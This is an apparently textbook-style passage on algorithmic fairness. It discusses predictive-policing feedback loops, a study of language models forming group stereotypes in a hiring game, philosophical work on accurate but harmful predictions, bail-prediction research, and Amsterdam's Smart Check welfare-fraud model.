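In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on the Oakland police department's records of drug crimes. No officer acted on its output. To estimate where people used drugs, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the drug crimes in police records were concentrated in poorer areas with mostly non-white residents.

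The algorithm would have sent police to those areas repeatedly. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the places the algorithm chose, its later predictions focused even more on those places.

The simulation shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, but the 20% is an assumption. Drug offences are also an unfavourable test. They rarely have a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. PredPol said it did not use its software to predict drug crime.

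*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports field evidence from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. On some days officers got maps of likely crime locations from an algorithm, and on others they got maps from the department's own crime analysts. There was no significant difference between the two in the racial composition of arrests. There were more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but no more relative to the amount of crime there.

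This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests much more racially unequal during the trial. We can learn little from it about whether either method was fair, because the analysts also relied on past police records. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so the loop in the urn model was less likely to develop. Brantingham and Mohler had also helped found PredPol.

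The two studies are compatible because Lum and Isaac simulated crimes that police mostly discover themselves, while the trial concerned crimes that the public mostly reports. Neither study followed a police department for years to see whether its records and patrols matched actual crime less closely over time.

Later evidence about PredPol's predictions is less favourable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could differences in reported crime rates between neighbourhoods.

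Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, when the police technology firm SoundThinking took over parts of the business. Predictive policing has continued. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reported that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of it, and in August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map by 2030. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, the kind the urn model describes.

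### A hiring game with no history

The loops in the policing examples start with records that are already unequal. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025; revised and presented at ICML in 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether unequal treatment could develop without such records.

A language model played a consultant who had to fill 40 vacancies in a fictional city. In each round it saw one job and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It chose one applicant, immediately learned whether the hire had succeeded, and scored a point if so. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model did not know this. Its weights did not change during the game, so its past decisions could affect later ones only through the conversation, which recorded each decision and its result.

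The 20 occupations fell into four classes, depending on whether people see them as requiring competence, warmth, both or neither. Doctors were in the class for both, lawyers in the one for competence, childcare aides in the one for warmth, and janitors in the one for neither. The *stratification index* measures how far each group ended up in particular classes. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes, their entropy is

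*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over repeated games. The table shows what the index would be if every group were equally concentrated.

| Shares of each group's hires in its four job classes | Entropy | Index |
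|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |

Random assignment scored 0.25 rather than 0 because ten hires per group are rarely spread perfectly evenly. People who played the same game in an earlier psychology experiment scored 0.84. The frontier models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

The jobs each group ended up in usually changed from one game to the next, so the models were mostly not repeating associations from their training text. When Wu and colleagues used real racial groups and stereotyped jobs instead, the assignments varied much less, which suggests that associations from the training text influenced them.

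To check for initial preferences, the researchers also gave each model single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 of its choices. They interpret the low scores as showing that the models began without systematic associations. This is less certain for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without written reasoning. It scored 0.23, whereas chance would produce only about 0.02 if each group got 100 of the 400 hires, and its assignments in the full game varied the least between repetitions. That model may have started with some preference, but such a preference can't explain the general result.

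### Too little exploration

A decision-maker who learns by trial and error has to choose between *exploiting* an option that has worked and *exploring* others that might be as good or better. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) connects this choice to stereotypes in people, who can come to see differences between groups that do not differ.

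In the hiring game, a model might choose an Aima as its first doctor, and that hire has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the model tries a Reku, who probably succeeds, and then keeps choosing Rekus for similar jobs. The record soon shows five successful Reku doctors and one unsuccessful Aima. Every entry is true, but the model gets no data on how a second Aima would have done. The lender had the same problem with the seven towns. The 90% success rate makes it worse here, because whichever group the model tries next will usually succeed, and the model will then keep choosing it.

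Every strategy in this game has an expected score of 36 points out of 40, so the models were not failing at their task by sticking with one group. Spreading the jobs evenly would have had the same expected score, but the instructions gave the models no reason to do so.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which each group really was best at one class of job. Success rates ranged from 75% to 90%, and afterwards GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 did not help. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it appears, because no strategy could have revealed much in 80 rounds. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one takes nearly 700 hires from each group. The result does show that the patterns the models settled on were poor guides to which group was best at each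 class of job.

### Why newer models did worse

Within each family of models, newer and larger versions separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 without written reasoning, more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the trend continued in the revised study, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias made up of separate questions, tended to do worse in the game.

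The researchers' explanation is that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes (quoted from the published version in Yildirim, 2026, *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*). A weak model may choose almost at random, while a stronger one detects that a group did well in similar jobs and picks from that group again.

This is plausible, and it means that a low score is not necessarily a sign of fairness, because the game cannot distinguish a model that treats groups fairly from one that ignores its evidence. Claude 3 Haiku's score was about what random assignment would produce, so it may have made little use of the results. It would have been a poor adviser to an employer whose applicants really did differ.

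### Rewarding variety

Most attempts to reduce the effect achieved little. Asking for written reasoning lowered scores slightly in most models, but often not significantly. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, significantly helped only one of the four models tested. Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, worked only in some cases.

The most effective change was to the objective. The researchers told the models that the mayor would pay a bonus for variety, calculated as

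bonus = 1 / (1 + number of people from the same group already hired in that class of job)

The first Aima hired in a class earned one extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. Almost all the models then spread jobs more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people did with the same bonus, but Gemini still spread them unevenly.

The bonus's success is unsurprising, because all applicants are equally likely to succeed and the bonus is the only part of the reward that depends on which group the model chooses. The bonus also specifies what fairness requires and how many points it is worth, which a request to be fair leaves to the model.

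The bonus also relies on an assumption about whether groups of applicants differ. When Wu and colleagues gave each group a real advantage in one class of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. An employer that doesn't know whether its applicants differ must therefore decide how many failed hires it would accept to avoid shutting out a capable group. This is another case of the argument from inductive risk, but here the choice also affects what evidence the employer will have next year.

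Giving the models more information helped too. In another version, where the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities, adding each person's age reduced the index by 0.43 on average, adding education reduced it by 0.59, and adding both reduced it by 0.70. The researchers conclude that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones. But the shape of a person's tattoo reduced the index by 0.44, slightly more than age did, so the contrast is less clear. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the models any information other than ethnicity.

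An employer could delete every biased record, start with a model that has no initial bias for or against any group, and still end up with one group in the good jobs because of a few chance events early on. Testing the model before use would not catch this, because the pattern would not exist yet.

How often this happens in real hiring is unknown. Recruiters have résumés, several applicants may come from the same group, and it can take a year to find out whether someone was a good hire. Real jobs also differ in difficulty. When the researchers varied the jobs' success rates from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it. The score of 0.60 is no higher than the human score in the original game but still well above chance.

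### When loops fade

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, so feedback does not always make a difference grow. Their condition is ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the weights change, γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and β measures how sensitive the loss's slope is to changes in the data and the weights. The lender with a cutoff at 20% does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can move a borrower to a much higher interest rate.

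Information that does not depend on the model's decisions also weakens a loop. Suppose residents in the policing example report crimes, adding as many records in each district as a daily patrol there would. If crime is equal, A's share of patrols now returns to 50% without any correction. If A has 25% more crime, its share of patrols settles at about 58%, close to its 56% share of crime, instead of approaching 100%. Ensign and colleagues likewise found that residents' reports reduce runaway feedback but do not entirely remove it. If people in one district trust the police less and report fewer crimes, however, the reports also distort the data.

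Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. If patrols deter burglars, a district that gets more patrols will have fewer burglaries to record, which counteracts the feedback loop. An earlier analysis of the Los Angeles trial estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average. Fybish and Susnjak call such loops *self-negating*, and give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon need readmission and offers them extra care. They contrast this with a model that predicts death. If doctors respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, which will then appear correct in the records.

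A self-negating loop can still do harm if the hospital retrains its model carelessly. Suppose 40% of patients of a certain type return without extra care and 15% return with it, and the hospital offers the care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 40%, the patients get the care, and only 15% return. A model retrained on those records predicts 15%, so the hospital withdraws the care and 40% return. The predictions will alternate between 40% and 15% with every retraining, and each model will be wrong about the patients it is used on. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received the extra care and predict what would happen to each patient without it.

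## When a harmful pattern is also accurate

Most of the problems described so far involve an error, such as an unfair review, a medical bill used as a measure of illness, or a record that reflects where police patrolled. Correcting the error usually improves the predictions. The hardest case for critics of neutrality is a model with no such error. Suppose a lender's records are complete, the label is exactly what the lender cares about, and the scores are calibrated within every group. Some applicants have a risk score of 30% because employer discrimination lowered their earnings. The lender would be right about the risk, so it is unclear what would be wrong with refusing them.

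### Compounding an injustice

Life insurers set prices by the chance that a customer will die while the policy is in force. Women abused by their partners are more likely to die, and those who leave are especially at risk of being killed, so an insurer with accurate data will charge them more. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that this accuracy does not settle whether the insurer should charge the higher price. Insurers have in fact treated abuse as a risk. *Insurance Discrimination Against Victims of Domestic Violence* (Fromson and Durborow, 2019) reports that in 1994 two companies denied a Pennsylvania woman health, life and disability cover because her medical records showed that her husband had abused her.

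Hellman's argument has four steps:

1. Injustice leaves some people with worse health, lower pay or fewer skills, and accurate data include these effects.
2. Someone *compounds* an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim's harm worse.
3. If an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against it, even for someone who had no part in the original wrong.
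4. Decisions based on accurate predictions often compound injustice, so there is often a moral reason against them.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. The insurer compounds the abuse because it uses the abuse to set the woman's price and so adds a financial loss to her injuries. A stranger who fails to help her may be at fault, but does not compound the abuse. Hellman extends the idea to an employer who rejects an applicant because she lacks skills that an unjustly underfunded school failed to teach her. The employer chose to select on skills, and her lack of them follows directly from the injustice, even though the employer isn't rejecting her *because* of the school.

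Better data would not help in such cases, because the applicant does lack the skills. Changing the features may not help either. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income, because discrimination has lowered many Black applicants' pay, and instead uses credit history, health and marital status, all of which discrimination may also have affected. She thinks machine learning could find predictors less connected to past injustice, but only if somebody tells the developers to look for them.

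One objection is that the principle forbids too much. In a society with a long history of injustice, most differences in skill, health and wealth are partly due to it, and a hospital still has to hire competent surgeons. Hellman replies that compounding an injustice is only one reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if a man is abusive because he was abused as a child, his partner is still entitled to leave him. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending, the principle may affect the decision only when applicants are nearly equal.

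This reply answers the objection but leaves the principle vague, since Hellman does not say how much weight the reason has. The principle gives the clearest guidance when avoiding the harm requires little sacrifice. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 10,000 customers are victims of abuse, and coverage costs the insurer $900 a year for each victim and $300 for each other customer. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium to cover these costs, each customer would pay $312. Most people would probably think it reasonable for the other customers to pay $12 more so that victims aren't charged triple.

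One insurer may not be able to do this alone. If half the other customers leave for a competitor that charges them $300, and 200 more victims join, the common price rises to about $345 and more customers have a reason to leave. Hellman therefore suggests a law may be necessary, and cites a 2015 article that found 42 US states had prohibited at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

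It is harder to explain why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Suppose an inherited heart condition gives another customer the same risk of dying. If the insurer has an equally strong reason not to charge him more, the principle is about bad luck in general, and the history of abuse makes no difference. If the reason is weaker in his case, someone has to explain why an insurer that wronged neither customer owes more to the one who was abused. Hellman is more confident about injustice but does not rule out a similar reason for misfortune. One could also object to the insurer's pricing because of its consequences, since it makes leaving an abuser more expensive. That objection doesn't depend on who caused the risk.

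### What an accurate statistic leaves out

In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) argues that people can be right about a statistic but wrong about the circumstances in which it would hold, which leads them into further mistakes. She calls these circumstances the statistic's *modal profile*. Someone who believes that 20% of borrowers in a district default also has some idea, usually unstated, of when that figure would hold. The modal profile determines whether the statistic is *projectable*, meaning that one can legitimately apply it to unobserved cases.

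Suppose 20% of a district's borrowers defaulted because its main factory closed. A loan officer who knows the correct rate but concludes that the residents are irresponsible will wrongly expect the same rate among residents who have moved away and found work, and across the whole district after the factory reopens.

Munton argues that this flaw affects statistics on any subject, so her account needs no special rule for beliefs about race or sex. It can still explain why generalisations about social groups are so often troubling. If people tend to assume that a group's circumstances reflect its nature, they will expect patterns in those circumstances to persist even under conditions that would end them.

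In a later article, *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) describes a conflict between two kinds of knowledge. Matching beliefs to the evidence helps people learn how the world is, but may make it harder to learn how it could be. For example, an employee who assumes that any woman she meets at her firm is a secretary may usually be right, but may be slow to recognise that women could run the firm. Munton thinks this can make it rational to neglect a group's base rate.

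A lender could reply that it doesn't need to know why people default. If conditions next month will be similar to last month's, and the model has predicted recent loans well, the 20% applies to the next applicants whatever the cause. This is a good defence of the prediction, because the mistaken belief that residents are irresponsible is the loan officer's and not part of the model's output. But the defence covers only the conditions in which the lender tested the model, and it doesn't show how to lower the default rate.

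### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Rima Basu makes the stronger claim that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. She describes a conference dinner where a guest mistakes a philosopher for a waiter and asks her to bring him water. Most of the waiters share her skin colour and most philosophers do not, so he has some evidence for his belief. Basu argues that he owes her an apology for the belief as well as the request.

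To show that the belief matters apart from any action, Basu imagines a security guard who believes a shopper has stolen her handbag but dislikes his employer too much to act. Basu thinks the guard still wrongs the shopper. The belief doesn't have to be false or careless either. In a film about the young Sherlock Holmes, Holmes correctly infers that Watson is fond of custard tarts from his figure and a stain on his lapel, and Watson finds this rude.

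Basu's explanation draws on P. F. Strawson, who contrasted being involved with people and observing them from outside. Holmes treats everyone as an object "to be studied, predicted, and managed", which also fairly describes how a lender uses a credit score. Basu adds that people owe more care to members of marginalised groups, whose sense of who they are is more vulnerable to how others see them.

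The main objection is that moral stakes are irrelevant to evidence. Believing that someone is a thief would be hurtful, but that doesn't make her any less likely to be one. Basu replies that evidence does not determine how much evidence is enough, and that we require more to convict someone of a crime than to settle a playground dispute. *Moral encroachment* is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. It resembles the argument from inductive risk. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2021) distinguishes moral encroachment from the claim that beliefs can wrong people.

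In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), Enoch and Spectre find a weakness in this reply. They discuss a recovering alcoholic who comes home sober but smelling of wine that a colleague spilled on him. Suppose his partner does not conclude that he has been drinking, but her confidence that he has rises from 10% to 80%. He would be hurt for much the same reason as if she had fully believed it. A higher standard for belief does not help him, because she has not formed the belief. A risk score is also a degree of confidence, so the higher standard does not apply to it either.

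Anyone who objects to her 80% confidence itself must hold that she should sometimes be less confident than her evidence warrants. Enoch and Spectre point out that this sounds incoherent from her own point of view, since she would have to think that the evidence supports 80% but that she will remain at 10%. A lender that lowered its estimates out of respect for applicants would have inaccurate estimates.

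Enoch and Spectre explain the mistaken-waiter case without supposing that beliefs can wrong anyone. Even if almost all the non-white people at an event are staff, it does not follow that *this* person probably is, unless there is reason to think she is typical of the group. Ordinary standards of evidence already count against the guest's belief, and if a racist attitude led him to jump to it, the moral wrong lies in that attitude. Enoch and Spectre also accept that people have moral duties connected with belief, such as hearing someone's explanation or looking for more evidence.

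Enoch and Spectre seem to have the stronger argument about risk scores. When a computer refuses a loan automatically, there may be nobody who believes anything about the applicant, and a calibrated 30% is a claim about people with the same score rather than a conclusion about her. But the duties Enoch and Spectre accept also apply to lenders. An applicant whose record looks bad because of one illness could reasonably complain if the lender gave her no chance to explain it, even if the 30% was accurate for people with her record.

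### Would rejecting algorithms help?

A court that abandons its risk tool must still decide whom to release before trial, and its judges will still try to predict who is dangerous. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that the inequality comes from prediction itself. Any prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past unless someone intervenes. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, a method that accurately projects those records forward will predict more arrests of Black people. A judge who relies on experience does the same thing less precisely than an algorithm. Mayson compares the algorithm to a clear mirror and the judge to a cloudy one, and thinks replacing the algorithm with the judge only makes the inequality harder to see.

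She also opposes adjusting an algorithm to equalise its results. In an analysis she cites of the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, equalising false positive rates without detaining more people would have raised violent crime by an estimated 7%, and 17% of those detained would have been low-risk. Equalising one measure can also widen the gap on another. When the criminologist Richard Berk equalised the ratio of false positives to false negatives in a tool for predicting rearrest, the gap between the shares of Black and white people it flagged rose from 16 to 19 percentage points.

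Mayson's argument shows that abandoning algorithms would not remove the inequality. She also says there is every reason to expect judges' predictions to be as unequal as an algorithm's, but her argument does not establish this. Judges might do better because they notice something the records omit, or worse because they add prejudices of their own. Finding out would require comparing their decisions with an algorithm's.

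### Judges and an algorithm in New York

The best-known comparison is in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and faced a bail decision. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the label was whether the defendant failed to return. The features were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. The researchers trained the model, a combination of many small decision trees, on some of the released defendants and tested it on others.

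Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again. This suggests that the judges were not reliably detaining the people most likely to miss court. But these outcomes are known only for defendants who were released, and the judges may have detained the other 51.5% because they seemed more dangerous in ways that the records do not include.

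The researchers dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who had similar cases because the courts assigned cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model can choose ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers know what all 90 did after their release. They can then compare how often the remaining 80 missed court with how often the strict judge's 80 did. In the actual data, the model's group missed court less often, which is good evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the strict judges.

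The study's main figures come from a simulation that applies the model to every defendant. The model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The paper calls this outcome "crime", though it mostly means missed court dates. It also reports reductions in every category of crime it examined, including violent crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

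The results support Mayson's point about prediction. When the model ranked people only by risk, about 90% of those selected for jail were Black or Hispanic, compared with 89% under the judges. But the findings also count against her pessimism about adjusting results. When the researchers required the model to release the same proportion of each racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23%. In New York, most of the gain was therefore compatible with less racial disparity, but the disparity fell only because the researchers required equal release rates.

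A judge may also care about things the model was not trained to predict, such as whether a defendant would lose her job. The researchers tested several other aims and still found gains, but they could not test every aim a judge might have. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is a reason to doubt that human discretion generally corrects an algorithm's mistakes, although the other 10% may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

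None of this shows that the algorithm is fair. Judges are a low standard if both they and the algorithm detain people who could safely go home. Discrimination by the algorithm itself is also hard to measure because of the same gap in the records, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*.

### One score, two uses

Mayson argues that courts should predict only the serious harms they want to prevent, and that a risk prediction cannot justify coercion if the data cannot measure that risk without racial distortion. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, decided in 2018 not to give judges scores for the risk of violence because it could not predict violence accurately enough. Where the data are good enough, Mayson wants the authorities to respond to risk with support rather than restraint whenever they can. An accurate algorithm would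 then show them where past inequality has left people at risk and who might need help.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants each have an accurately predicted 30% risk of default, and many of them earn little because of past discrimination. One lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. Another, with the same information, offers them the loan with a budget adviser and the right to postpone two payments.

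Under Hellman's principle, the lender that refuses compounds the discrimination, because it uses one of the effects of that discrimination to deny applicants something they want. The other lender uses the same information without making anyone worse off, so Hellman's objection is to the response and not to the prediction. But if a borrower who defaults will lose her home, lending to someone with a high risk of default may harm her more than refusing would, and the principle could then count against the loan.

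Munton's point matters more for the lender that offers support. A lender can refuse people knowing only that about 300 of the 1,000 would default on ordinary terms, but it needs to know why they would default in order to help them. Suppose the adviser and the postponed payments cost $400 per borrower, or $400,000 in total, and each default costs the lender $5,000. The 30% score is equally accurate whether 150 or only 50 of the 300 would default solely because their pay is irregular. If 150 would, the support prevents those defaults and saves $750,000. If only 50 would, it saves $250,000 and the lender loses $150,000 overall.

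Basu's concern applies to both lenders, since each treats applicants as people whose behaviour it can predict. A letter offering help because someone is likely to fail could be as insulting as a refusal. But Basu accepts that predicting what people will do can be a way of caring for them, and that people sometimes invite such predictions. A lender could therefore ask applicants whether it may use their scores to offer support. Consent would matter even more in a court, where a judge can jail someone for missing a compulsory counselling session.

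Adding a recommendation to a score can change decisions without changing the prediction. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges found it less risky to release someone when they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. Whoever decides which scores lead to a recommendation to release therefore has some influence over who goes to jail, even if every score is correct.

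Checking whether the 30% prediction is accurate, and under what conditions, is separate from deciding how to respond to it, including where to set the threshold, what to do with people above it and who pays. The example of the two lenders supports the claim that a model is a tool, because the model's accuracy doesn't favour either use. But prediction and response aren't fully separate, because the intended response often determines what developers choose to predict. A lender deciding whom to refuse needs to predict the chance of default on ordinary terms. A lender that wanted to help would need to predict how much support would reduce each applicant's risk, and it can't learn that from old loans if nobody offered those borrowers support.

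## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud-detection model

Developers who accept that learning from data involves value judgements can still try to make those judgements well. Amsterdam's welfare department tried to do this with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. It had reason to be careful because, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. Officials had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, though how much it contributed is unclear. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

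Rotterdam had meanwhile been scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients since 2017, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Its model used 315 features, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Reporters at the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, changed one trait at a time in the records and scored everybody again. People were 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group if their records listed their Dutch as poor rather than good, and 1.25 times as likely if they were listed as women rather than men. Parents were over-represented too. The reporters had no data on who had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether these gaps matched real differences. The city's code included a test for such gaps, but the city confirmed that it had never used it. It suspended the model in 2021, after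 other internal checks found bias that the city could not remove.

### What Smart Check was meant to find

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to replace the caseworker's first reading. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the model and on tests that the city ran for the reporters. It lists the city's aims: fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than caseworkers. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

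The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff interpreted this label subjectively. The records also covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. More than half of the investigations were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

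The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that resembles the lender's in the first section but replaces each fixed weight with a curve learned from the data:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *f*₁(assets) + *f*₂(number of addresses) + …))

Here *b* is a constant, and each *f* is the amount one feature adds to or subtracts from the total, so an official can see which facts raised an applicant's score. Smart Check had 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They did not assume this was enough. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) calls structural bias "a social issue first and a technical issue second".

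### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

To test for bias, the city had to decide what to compare. The table shows how the first version of the model did on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
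| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the second measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and on the other three it was harder on everyone else. The city decided on moral grounds to equalise the false positive share, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that rate measured the model's efficiency and reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

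The chosen measure also has the practical advantage of requiring outcomes only for the people the model flags. Calculating the false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged people had done nothing wrong. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) points out that in fraud detection nobody knows this number without further assumptions.

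But an equal false positive share can leave honest people unequally exposed. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had something worth investigating, in the investigators' judgement. Suppose the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7%. The model would then have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 34% of the non-Dutch ones. Because the base rates differed, the city could not have equalised both measures, so it had to decide whether it owed equal treatment to groups as a whole or to the innocent people in them.

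### Reweighting the records

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few developers do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

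The team corrected the model by *reweighting*, which changes how much each training record counts. In the textbook version, the weight of a record is

weight = (size of its group × number of records with its label) / (total records × number in its group with its label)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, half were of people with a Western nationality. Investigators found something in 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones.

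| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 200 records, weight 1.25 | 300 records, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 300 records, weight 0.83 | 200 records, weight 1.25 |

During training, the computer multiplies the loss on each record by its weight, so investigation-worthy records count for 50% of each group. A feature that predicted the label only as a proxy for nationality therefore no longer helps predict it, like yoga in the hiring example. The developers need people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it.

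Reweighting makes sense if the gap in the records is an artefact, for instance because caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners. But the gap could be real, since people whose first language isn't Dutch may well make more mistakes on a Dutch form. In that case, the new model will underestimate the chance of a mistake in one group and overestimate it in the other. Weerts stresses that the data alone cannot show whether such a gap comes from bad measurement or from inequality in society, so someone has to find out how it arose.

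The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false discovery rates grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting, though, added no information that would have made Smart Check more accurate.

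### The live pilot

By the spring of 2023, the city was confident in the model, which had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

That summer the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. One employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but they increased. The applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged. The model's bias had also changed direction.

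| Whom each wrongly flagged more often | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

### Why the correction did not last

The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. The model was trained on records in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, then used on applicants of whom a far smaller share did. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases but only 7% of live ones deserve investigation, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true figure could be quite different, but the scores were clearly too high. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would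 have solved this problem. A higher threshold would probably also have made a larger share of the flags correct.

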